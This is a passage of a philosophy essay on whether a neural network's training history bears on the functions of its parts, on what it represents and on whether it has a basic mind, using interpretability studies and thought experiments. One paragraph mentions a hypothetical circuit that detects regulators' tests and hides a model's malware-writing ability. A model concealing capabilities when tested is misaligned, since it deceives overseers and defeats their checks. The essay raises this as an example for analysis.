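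Cojocariu connects his argument with basic minds by accepting Hutto and Myin's idea that animals can be directed at things without having mental states with content. He describes this directedness as a stable pattern that a creature forms by meeting things and caring about them. A cat has such a pattern for mice, and he thinks that training on text can't produce one. But he also requires experience, whereas the case for a contentless standard of success relied only on what the frog needs or what its past responses achieved. Without that requirement, his objection still applies to a model that has only processed text, but it has much less force against a machine that learned by acting.

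## 2024 to 2026: functions assigned by interpretability research and by users' purposes

Interpretability researchers usually experiment on the finished network, while philosophers who base functions on training have to ask how the network came to have its weights. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical aim, such as controlling it better. Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms that result. For example, one small network learned to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, by a method based on waves of different frequencies. Researchers understood the method only after the network had learned it.

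Interpretability researchers often describe the "function" or "role" of a part of a network. Their methods fit Cummins's theory, in which a part's function is its contribution to a capacity of the whole system.

### Finding out what a part does

A typical study has five steps:

1. Choose a capacity. For example, a language model may be able to name the head of state of the country that the football manager Fernando Santos comes from. It presumably has to get from Santos to Portugal, and from Portugal to its president.
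2. Divide the network into parts. One option is to use its attention heads, which are small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.
3. Change the activity of one part. Researchers can ablate a head, which means disabling it, or patch it, which means replacing its activity with its activity on a different text.
4. Measure how the model's response changes.
5. State what the part contributes, for instance that a certain head helps to supply the country.

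None of these steps requires any knowledge of how training produced the weights.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, used this method on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million weights. They wanted to know why a model that has learned a new fact, such as who is now prime minister, often can't use it to work out which party the prime minister leads. They studied two-step questions and paired each with an altered version about someone else. For example, they changed the question about Santos to one about Lionel Messi, which changed the country to Argentina.

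They then measured how far each head's activity on the original question could restore the original response. A common way to calculate such an effect is

effect = (patched − altered) ÷ (original − altered).

Suppose the model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.6 on the original question and 0.1 on the altered one. If patching one head raises the probability on the altered question to 0.3, that head's effect is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. An effect of 1 would mean patching the head had restored the probability to 0.6.

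Zhao and colleagues measured each head's effect on the intermediate step (here, the country) and on the final answer over 100 cases. Some heads mainly restored the intermediate step, others mainly the answer, and many did both. The heads that mainly restored the intermediate step tended to come earlier in the network, as we would expect if the model finds the country first.

This functional analysis is much like the one of the headlights, but it is less impressive by Cummins's standards because getting from Santos to Portugal, though simpler than answering the whole question, isn't very different in kind. A fuller analysis would explain how the heads do it using multiplication and addition.

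The same researchers ranked the connections inside the model by how much they mattered and kept the top 4,000 as a circuit. When they taught the model new facts by adjusting only the parts in this circuit, it answered 50.4 per cent of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 35.0 per cent for the best earlier method and 24.1 per cent for fine-tuning without the circuit as a guide. The circuit evidently includes parts that matter, but this method didn't use the distinction between the two kinds of heads, so its success doesn't confirm their roles.

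### When other parts take over

Disabling a network's parts one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a network has two parts, and either is enough for it to answer a question. Disabling either one alone changes nothing because the other still works. Someone who ran only these two tests would conclude that neither part contributes.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* by disabling parts in many combinations. They estimate each part's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages what the part adds to every possible combination of the others. In the example, A adds everything if B is disabled and nothing if B is working, so A and B each have a value of one half.

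The researchers applied this method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each piece of text. The researchers measured how much each of the 256 experts contributed to doing arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the first layer was important for all these tasks. Average accuracy was 87.8 per cent with every expert active, and removing this one caused a 16 per cent drop. Removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference.

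Dixit and colleagues then gave the model a set of school mathematics problems, of which it normally solved about 65 per cent. They removed experts according to how much each had contributed to arithmetic:

| Experts removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The one that contributed least | Slight rise |
| The 70 that contributed least | Fall of 14 per cent |
| One that contributed a great deal | Fall of about the same size |
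| The 40 that contributed most | Fall to zero |

The model could evidently compensate for losing many of its less important experts. The researchers suggest that the router sometimes chose the least useful expert when another would have done better. On Cummins's theory, an expert that only hinders the model has no function in solving these problems, because it doesn't help explain how the model solves them.

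A Shapley value is a better measure of how much a part contributes than a single ablation, but it doesn't show what the part does. Parts A and B might each have a value of a half because they do the same thing, or because they provide two different routes to the answer.

### One effect, several explanations

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. Suppose that a model can no longer name Portugal after researchers disable one of its heads. The head is causally relevant, but there are several possible explanations:

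- The head supplies the country.
- It suppresses the names of other countries.
- Later parts need a signal of the usual strength from it, whatever information the signal carries.

Hu and colleagues give a similar example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted. But if they permanently destroy the region, the bird later recovers its song. Sudden silencing does its damage partly by disturbing other circuits, so the immediate effect doesn't reliably show what the region itself does. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a disabled attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

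Better experiments can rule out some explanations. While a mouse waits to make a movement, an area on each side of its brain shows preparatory activity. This activity might depend on one side alone, or each side might be able to restore the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can keep the preparation going and help the other recover. Hu and colleagues recommend the same approach for networks: work out in advance which changes each explanation predicts, then look for those changes.

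These difficulties don't count against Cummins's definition. They show that finding out a part's causal-role function takes more than observing that the part matters.

### Are functions in a network cheap?

Critics of Cummins object that his theory assigns functions to almost anything, such as rain clouds that water crops. Experiments can rule out some supposed functions in networks. Researchers can often train a probe to read information from a network's activity even though the network doesn't use that information. Hu and colleagues mention language models that encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. If changing this activity doesn't affect the output, and no other part of the network compensates for the change, the activity has no function in producing the output.

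However, this test depends on what we count as a part. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a simple circuit with two pairs of inputs. It answers "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. There are at least two ways to build it:

- In design A, one part checks whether the first pair matches, another checks whether the second pair matches, and the output is "yes" if the two parts agree.
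- In design B, one part checks the first pair, another works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer.

Suppose that the first pair matches and the second doesn't:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Part that checks the first pair | Yes | Yes |
| Other part | No (the second pair doesn't match) | No (the final answer) |
| Output | No | No |
| Output if we force the first-pair part to "no" | Yes | No |

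No single part of design B checks the second pair, but its two parts agree exactly when the second pair matches. If any combination of activity counts as a part, design B therefore contains something that tracks the second pair. We could even alter this "part" by changing both real parts together in a complicated way. Geiger and colleagues warn that if we are too lax about how a computation maps onto a physical system, we may end up with far too many claims about what the system represents.

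We could avoid this by counting only components that we can change separately, such as single neurons. But Sharkey and colleagues explain that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across many neurons. One popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, and the settings researchers choose for it affect whether they get a few broad patterns or many narrow ones.

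In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and which of these matters most depends on what they want to explain. This view fits Cummins's account, which defines functions relative to an analysis. The lack of a single correct division is also not a problem for most research, because two useful descriptions of a network at different scales can both be true.

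The choice of capacity is a bigger problem for a theory of mind. Researchers could take 100 questions that a model gets wrong and find the heads that help produce those answers. Relative to that analysis, the heads' function would be to produce wrong answers. The experiments would be just as rigorous as those on right answers, but they wouldn't show which kind of answer the model was supposed to give.

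### Roman concrete

People who use a model to answer questions want right answers, and that purpose might supply the missing standard, but they usually have no purposes for the model's parts. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argued that the components of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how those components work. For example, nobody intends a particular attention head to supply a country in the way that an engineer who installs a relay intends it to close a circuit.

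A paper for a June 2026 conference, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, replies that intentions can give parts their functions indirectly. It defines "deployment functions" at two levels:

1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
2. A part of the system has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F.

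The paper's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped to provide it. According to the paper, forming the plates was therefore a function of the minerals. In the same way, an attention head can have the function of supplying a country if this helps a chatbot to answer its users' questions, even if nobody has heard of the head and pre-training only rewarded the model for predicting text.

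The example shows that a part can serve a purpose without anyone knowing how, but it doesn't rule out a historical explanation. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton argues that neither makers' intentions nor current uses determine what artefacts are for, and proposes an etiological account like Millikan's instead. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because harbours made with it lasted, that success helps explain why later concrete contained those minerals. A better test would be the first batch made from a new recipe. Its minerals would have their function as soon as people used the concrete in the sea on the deployment account, but only after the recipe had been reused because it worked on a selected-effects account, which likewise gives the skin of the first thick-skinned fly no function yet.

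### Failing the users

According to the conference paper, deployment functions have three advantages. The first is that they allow for malfunction, unlike Cummins's functions. A chatbot for answering factual questions is supposed to answer them correctly, so a part that doesn't make its usual contribution is malfunctioning, not merely behaving differently.

This works well for occasional failures. If a head normally helps by supplying the right country but supplies Argentina for Santos, it has failed by the standard of the users' purpose. The definition is less clear when a part stops working for good. Suppose an error in copying the file of weights ruins the head completely. It now contributes nothing to answering questions, so by the definition it has no deployment function and can't malfunction. The paper refers to a part's "characteristic contribution", which suggests comparing the ruined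 head with intact copies or with its own earlier condition. But the first comparison brings back the problem of the epidemic that damages most hearts, and the second makes function depend on history again.

The second advantage is that deployment functions allow for misrepresentation. If a part has the function of carrying information about something and fails to do so, it misrepresents that thing. Users' purposes can even help where the training history leaves a question open, as with the network whose detectors for food and for small dark things always agreed in training. If people use it to find food, responding to a speck is an error. But this standard applies to the whole network. The connection from the second detector might still have the function of signalling food or small dark things, since either description explains how it usually helps.

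Deployment functions and etiological functions both allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, so the paper's case for preferring deployment functions depends on the third advantage, explanatory relevance. The paper argues that interpretability researchers mostly want to predict and correct failures and make models more useful, so they care about how a model's parts contribute to present tasks, not about what training once favoured.

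This describes much, but not all, of the field's work. Sharkey and colleagues also want to predict when a model will acquire an ability during training, and to monitor models for signs of dangerous thinking. Williams and colleagues imagine a circuit that detects when regulators are testing a model and hides the model's ability to write malicious software. No honest user or developer wants this, so the circuit has no deployment function, but researchers would still want to know what it does. Under Cummins's theory, they can say that it helps the model evade oversight. They could say the same under an etiological theory if training had rewarded the concealment. Under the deployment account, they could treat the circuit as an obstacle to what the model is for, but that wouldn't explain how the circuit works.

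A chatbot's user and the company that runs it may also want incompatible things, as when a swindler asks for fraudulent emails and the company wants the chatbot to refuse. If it refuses, the parts responsible perform their function by the company's standard but prevent the system from performing its function by the swindler's. The definition gives design, deployment and use equal weight, so it would need a further rule to decide which standard applies.

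### Whose target is it?

The conference paper proposes deployment functions as a basis for what AI systems represent. Using them to explain a basic mind would be harder, because people can use a creature for a purpose that isn't its own.

In parts of China and Japan, people have traditionally fished with cormorants. The fisherman ties a cord around the bird's throat so that it can catch large fish but can't swallow them. When the bird brings up a large fish, the fisherman gets what he wanted, but the bird misses a meal. If the fisherman lost interest in fish, the bird would still hunt for food.

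Two people could own identical robots that pick up small red things, with one owner using a robot to harvest berries and the other using a robot to clear a path. If each robot picks up a red pebble, the harvesting robot has failed by its owner's standards and the path-clearing robot has succeeded. If the owners swapped purposes while the robots' arms were still moving, the first robot would succeed and the second would fail, although nothing about the robots had changed.

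Millikan accepts that identical things can differ in this way, as Davidson and Swampman do on her theory, but she traces the difference to their own histories. The robots differ because of what somebody else wants. They are also unlike sheepdogs, because a person can start using a robot for a new purpose without shaping it.

Garson's warning about circularity also applies here, since users' purposes are states of mind. A philosopher could avoid the circle by giving animal and artificial minds different bases, but a machine's mind would then depend on somebody else's mind in a way that a frog's doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that language models can have "intrinsic meaning", and a standard that changes with the user's wishes seems too external to provide it.

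In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin takes a more promising approach to identifying what belongs to the system itself. He asks what distinguishes the simplest agents from things that aren't agents, and leaves aside planning, emotion and reflection because none of them seems essential. He starts from Dretske's theory, according to which a blue jay avoids monarch butterflies because of what it has learned. If someone then uses the jay to find out which butterflies are poisonous, the jay does not gain a new aim.

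A machine's own standard might also come from how it works now. The forum post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests that a system's mechanisms for compensating for disturbances can define what counts as an error, even if nobody intended them to. If the mechanisms all work to keep the system tracking the same thing, losing track of it is a failure.

Language models can compensate when researchers disable part of them, but that isn't enough to give a model a standard of its own. A bridge with spare cables stays up when one snaps, but it isn't trying to stay up. The robots would have a better claim to a standard of their own if they could detect that they had dropped something, reach for it again and stop once they had it. But if holding a pebble made them stop just as holding a berry did, picking up a pebble would be a mistake only by the standard of the owner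 who wanted berries.

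## The question in 2026: would training be irrelevant on a history-free account?

The owner of a berry-picking robot can give it a new purpose in a moment, and a researcher can work out what its parts do without knowing how it was trained. If functions depend only on present facts like these, training may be irrelevant to whether the robot has a basic mind, depending on what "irrelevant" means.

Sunburn is a useful comparison. A sunlamp can leave skin in exactly the same state as an afternoon on the beach would, but the result isn't sunburn, because sunburn has to come from the sun. Skin can be just as red whether the sun or a lamp reddened it. Still, if we know that a friend fell asleep on the beach, we have evidence that the friend's skin is red before we see it.

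Training could matter to a basic mind in the same three ways:

- **Constitutive:** training could be part of what makes a network minded, as the sun is part of what makes a burn a sunburn. Two networks that are exactly alike now could then differ in whether they have a basic mind.
- **Causal:** training could produce the organisation that makes the network minded.
- **Evidential:** training could help people judge what that organisation is like when they can't examine it fully.

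A history-free account of function removes only the constitutive role, and it removes that only if history can't matter to a mind in some way that bypasses functions. Let O be everything about a system's present organisation and surroundings, and let H be its history. Then

P(basic mind | O, H) = P(basic mind | O).

Once we know all of O, learning H doesn't change the probability. But nobody knows all of O for a large network, so H can still raise or lower the probability a great deal. The equation is also compatible with training being the only practical way to produce O.

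### Five robots in a café

Suppose that a network with 7 billion weights controls a robot arm. Engineers trained it by rewarding it whenever there was a cup in the robot's hand, and a café uses it to clear tables. Compare five robots with identical arms:

1. The *original* runs the network that the engineers trained.
2. The *copy* runs a duplicate of the original's file of weights.
3. The *fluke* runs the same weights, but a random number generator produced them.
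4. The *imitator* runs a different network, which engineers trained to send the same commands as the original in response to the same camera images. It never got a reward for holding a cup.
5. The *resold robot* is the original after a garden centre buys it to pick up flowerpots that look like cups. Nobody has changed its weights.

The table shows which functions each account assigns to the network or its parts. Having a function isn't enough for having a mind, so the table alone doesn't settle whether the network has one.

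| Account | Original | Copy | Fluke | Imitator | Resold robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected-effects | None from gradient descent alone | Picking up cups, if people copied it because it beat rivals | None | None from gradient descent alone | No new function yet |
| Learning-based | Picking up cups | Picking up cups | None until it learns | Matching the original | Still picking up cups |
| Causal-role | Whatever helps to explain the capacity we choose | Same as the original | Same as the original | Similar, but its parts may divide the work differently | Same as the original |
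| Propensity | None, unless staying in service counts as survival | Same as the original | Same as the original, unless its habitat depends on history | Same as the original, if it works as well | Depends on the new surroundings |
| Organisational | None | None | None | None | None |
| Deployment | Clearing cups | Clearing cups, once the café uses it | None until someone uses it | Clearing cups | Picking up flowerpots |

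On the selected-effects account, the copy can have a function that the original lacks, much as the thick-skinned fly's descendants have one that the first such fly lacks. Gradient descent doesn't produce rival networks, so on a strict version of the account it doesn't give the original a function. But if the engineers trained several networks and copied only the best, the copy exists because its ancestor picked up cups better than its rivals did. The copy also passes Millikan's test for copying, since different weights in the original would have produced different weights in the copy. Millikan could still say that the original has a derived function, which it inherits from the engineers' purposes.

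On a learning-based account, the copy has its functions even though it never learned anything itself, because its weights result from training. The fluke has no such connection to training. The imitator was trained, but to match the original. If the original always misses cups with two handles, training rewards the imitator for missing them too, so missing them is a success at matching the original and a failure only by the café's standard.

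The propensity account is the least stable, because a robot arm isn't alive. Even if we count staying in service as survival, we have to say what the robot's natural habitat is. If a habitat has to be defined by history, as Millikan argues, then the original's habitat might be the range of situations it was trained in, and the fluke wouldn't have one. Training would then be constitutively relevant again, even though the account was supposed to do without history.

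None of the robots maintains itself, so none of them has functions on the organisational account. If the arms could charge themselves and repair their own motors, the original, the copy and the fluke would all gain functions. The original has deployment functions that the fluke lacks, but only until the café starts using the fluke.

### Guessing 7 billion weights

The fluke is extraordinarily unlikely. If each weight is a 16-bit number, the file contains 7 billion × 16 = 112 billion bits. A generator that chooses each bit by the equivalent of a fair coin toss gets them all right with probability

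2^(−112 billion) = 10^(−112 billion × 0.30103) ≈ 10^(−34 billion),

where 0.30103 is the logarithm of 2 to base 10. There are about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so this is like correctly guessing which atom somebody has in mind about 420 million times in a row.

The calculation is for exactly the same weights, but slightly different ones might do just as well. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely random starting weights are to land close enough to the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, to give almost the same predictions. The estimate is about 1 in 10^(360 million). We can't compare this directly with the coin-toss figure, because the paper draws the weights from a different distribution. Its method also tends to underestimate the probability and leaves out networks that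 behave in the same way with very different weights, but drawing weights at random is still clearly not a practical way to make a language model.

This improbability doesn't settle whether the fluke has functions. Every other setting of the 7 billion weights is equally unlikely under the coin-toss method, including settings that only make the arm twitch. Chance can also easily produce smaller networks. The two-weight network that responds to food has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible settings if each weight has 16 bits. A laptop could generate random settings until it hit the trained one. We could then ask whether the randomly generated network's weights have the same functions as the trained network's, and nobody could dismiss the case as too improbable.

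Weights set by pure luck are so unlikely to work that anyone who finds a robot that clears tables well can be practically certain its weights didn't arise that way. Training therefore keeps its causal role on a history-free account, and its role as evidence depends partly on that causal role.

Chance can also be combined with selection. Scherlis and Belrose describe an earlier method called "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until it finds a network that does well enough on the training examples. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks handled new examples about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Because the procedure keeps a network for what it does and rejects the others, a selected-effects theorist could attribute a function to the network as a whole while denying one to an untested network with the same weights.

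### A sum written in gas

Abram Demski's post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, on the forum LessWrong, considers what to say about such accidents. Demski favours a version of teleosemantics on which a thing's meaning is what some process has optimised it to reflect. James Diacoumis had objected that no process has optimised the thoughts of Swampman, the chance-made duplicate of a person. Demski replies by distinguishing two senses of "optimised":

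- Something is "historically-optimized" if an optimising process shaped it.
- Something is "structurally-optimized" if we can predict its features well by supposing that it serves a purpose, whatever its past.

Swampman's first thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. The same is true of a cloud of gas whose atoms happen to spell out "1+1=2", as some cloud probably will, given enough space and time. If structure is enough for meaning, both the thoughts and the gas mean something, but if history is necessary, neither does. Demski sees a reasonable case for either option and is content to let people choose.

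Diacoumis thinks we can treat the cases differently without appealing to history. A frog's visual system produces a signal that its tongue muscles use. Swampman has parts related in this way, but the gas doesn't. Diacoumis holds that systems normally acquire content through an optimising process, but that present causal roles are enough to constitute it. By this reasoning, the fluke's weights are like the gas while they are stored on a disk and like Swampman once they control an arm.

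This makes the structural option easier to accept than Demski supposes. But Diacoumis admits that the option may leave open which use of a signal counts. A signal that helps the fluke grasp cups also helps it grasp flowerpots, and the fluke's present wiring may fit both descriptions equally well. This is the old problem of finding a standard of success, and it would arise even if everyone agreed that the gas means nothing.

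One commenter suggests that the person who invents the Swampman story is Swampman's optimiser, because most random creatures that could speak English would talk nonsense, and the inventor picks one that makes sense. But choosing which imaginary case to describe doesn't cause anything to happen in that case, whereas the test in Guess & Check determines which network survives.

### What training is evidence of

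Neuroscientists already use history to support claims about inner workings. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* discusses a 2014 experiment by Yamins and colleagues. They trained a network to recognise objects in photographs without using brain recordings. They then recorded how neurons in monkeys' brains responded to 1,600 photographs. The network's highest layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the variation in the activity of individual neurons in a late stage of the visual system. The other models they tested predicted about half as much.

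Researchers often explain such results by similar pressures on the brain and the network. Evolution and learning fitted the brain to recognise objects, training fitted the network to do the same, and perhaps only a few kinds of solution work well. If so, knowing how a capacity arose narrows down how the system is likely to work.

Elber-Dorozko accepts that history is evidence but thinks researchers use it too freely. A scientist who had never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and model it as a radiator. Both heat up when connected to electricity, but the model misses how the bulb produces heat, because the bulb is designed to give light. Similarly, people can play chess, but evolution didn't shape their brains for chess, so a program built only to play it will probably work differently. Inferring similar workings from similar pressures is justified only if a distinct process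 of optimisation produced the capacity in both systems.

The training task can also be too narrow. A network that learns only to tell zebras from tigers might just check for black and white. People can't rely on that, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards. Similarly, the café robot might have learned to grab anything white on a brown table. If we know what it encountered in training, we can work out which shortcuts to test for, even if its functions don't depend on its past.

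Elber-Dorozko explicitly distinguishes constitution from evidence. Two systems with different histories can perform a task in the same way, and a philosopher can deny that history determines what a brain computes but still need history to find out what it computes. Cases in which a system's history is a poor guide to its present computation are too rare to justify ignoring history, since "swamp-people never happen". This argument is stronger for brains than for artificial networks. Researchers can read and change every weight in a network, so they depend less on its past, although they still have to work out what the weights do together.

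A system's history can provide evidence about it, but can also weaken the evidence from its behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, compare an alien that arrives by spaceship and greets us with a robot designed to mimic human greetings. They think we should presume that the alien is conscious but not that the robot is, even if the two behave equally well. A toy that says "hello" makes that sound because children recognise it as a greeting, so the sound is no evidence that the toy means to greet anyone. Pre-training similarly adjusts a language model to match human text, whatever the world beyond the text is like.

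Schwitzgebel and Pober don't conclude that mimics lack consciousness. A butterfly that mimics a poisonous species might be poisonous too, perhaps because producing the poison was the easiest way to get the right wing pattern. They also say their argument would no longer apply to models that learned mainly by pursuing goals in the world.

This argument has to be about evidence, as a chance-made twin of a chatbot shows. The twin isn't a mimic by the argument's definition, because nobody's reaction to human language explains its outputs. But if we knew that the two were exactly alike inside, it would be odd to be more confident that the twin was conscious than that the chatbot was, unless we thought that consciousness itself depended on history. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sensibly concludes that we should look at a model's inner organisation, since training gives its humanlike behaviour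 a competing explanation.

But an explanation by training doesn't always compete with one that mentions a mind. As *Deflating Deflationism* points out, continuing "2 + 2 =" is both text prediction and arithmetic. Learning to predict text could therefore involve learning to calculate. We can't tell from the training objective alone whether a model learned to calculate or found a shortcut.

Similar inner workings don't settle what a network's states are about either. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that as models improve, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even when they were built differently or handle different kinds of data. Their "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that the models are converging on the structure of reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (International Conference on Machine Learning, July 2026), Landau and Keren argue that this similarity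 between models doesn't determine what their states represent, or distinguish a correct representation from an error.

They also report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance agreement. Many of the apparent similarities disappeared when the researchers corrected for this, though some local ones remained. The original café robot and the fluke would agree perfectly on any measure of agreement, so no such measure could show whether the content of their states depends on history.

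### Letting history choose the capacity

A supporter of Cummins could use training history only to pick out which of the system's capacities we should analyse. Present causal roles would still determine what each part contributes.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* has an example we can use to test this. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news. A language model still names Warsaw as the capital. This answer is a success if the model's training rewarded only the prediction of likely text, because most people would still write "Warsaw", but it is a failure if fine-tuning rewarded true answers. The same parts produce the answer in both cases, and we can use the training history to decide whether to analyse the capacity to predict text or the capacity to answer questions correctly.

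Suppose the two models have identical weights and differ only in their histories, yet one succeeds and the other fails. If being directed at something requires a standard of success, and history supplies that standard, then history is constitutively relevant, even though the parts have their causal roles without it.

The supporter could say instead that history only suggests which analysis will be useful, just as knowing that a bulb is for giving light helps us understand why it gets hot. History then isn't part of what constitutes a mind, but it doesn't supply the standard either. So the proposal either makes training constitutive or gives it the evidential role it already had.

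### Can the fluke learn its way to a function?

Landau and Keren think the Swampman case isolates a central question for AI, which is whether content requires the right origin or can come from learning, design and use. They favour Shea's answer that even a system made by chance can acquire content by learning from feedback. Demski similarly suggests that Swampman's brain would soon begin to adjust his thoughts to fit the world.

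The fluke is in a worse position than Swampman, because running a network doesn't normally change its weights. It could clear tables for years without learning anything in the relevant sense. Engineers could start training it, but the two-weight network shows how strange the result might be. Suppose the network sometimes gets food alone and sometimes a small dark thing alone, and should respond only to food:

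| Chance-made weights | Errors | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for food, 0.1 for small dark things | Small | Moves the weights towards 1 and 0 |
| 1 for food, 0 for small dark things | None | Leaves the weights where they are |

If weights get their functions from training that changes them, an inaccurate network gains functions but a perfect one never does, because training leaves it unchanged. A large network would always make some errors, but it still seems wrong that a network should have less claim to functions because it already works better.

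A learning theorist could reply that feedback maintains the perfect weights, since training *would* correct them if they drifted. This is a good reply, but it appeals to a disposition that the network and its training procedure have from the start, so a theorist who accepts it no longer needs anything to have happened in the past.

Shea's theory offers a better option, because it also counts outcomes that help a system to persist. If the café keeps the fluke robot because it clears tables, then clearing tables helps to explain why the robot is still there. After a month, clearing tables could be a task function of the robot without any change in its weights. But the robot would then work the same way on its thirtieth day as on its first. Richmond's doubt about whether selection history helps to explain how a brain works applies just as strongly to a month of satisfactory service. The robot's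 success would also still depend on what somebody else wants, in this case the café owner.

### A training history isn't enough

Training is relevant, but a training history is not enough for a mind. Suppose engineers shuffle the original robot's 7 billion weights. Every number in the file still comes from training, but the arm now only twitches. An etiological theorist might say that the robot's parts have functions they can no longer perform, but the robot is no more geared to respond to cups than a frog with ruined eyes is geared to respond to flies.

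A system can also work perfectly and yet be so simple that hardly anyone would say it was directed at anything. One example is the network with a single weight, which learned from its errors to turn 2 into 6. Landau and Keren make a related point about representation, which they think depends both on how a state arose and on what later parts of the system do with it.

Present organisation therefore matters even on accounts that make history necessary. Rewarding the café robot for holding cups might have taught it to go after a cup it has dropped, or only to close its hand in the places where cups usually stood. Somebody has to move the cups and watch what the robot does to find out which it learned.
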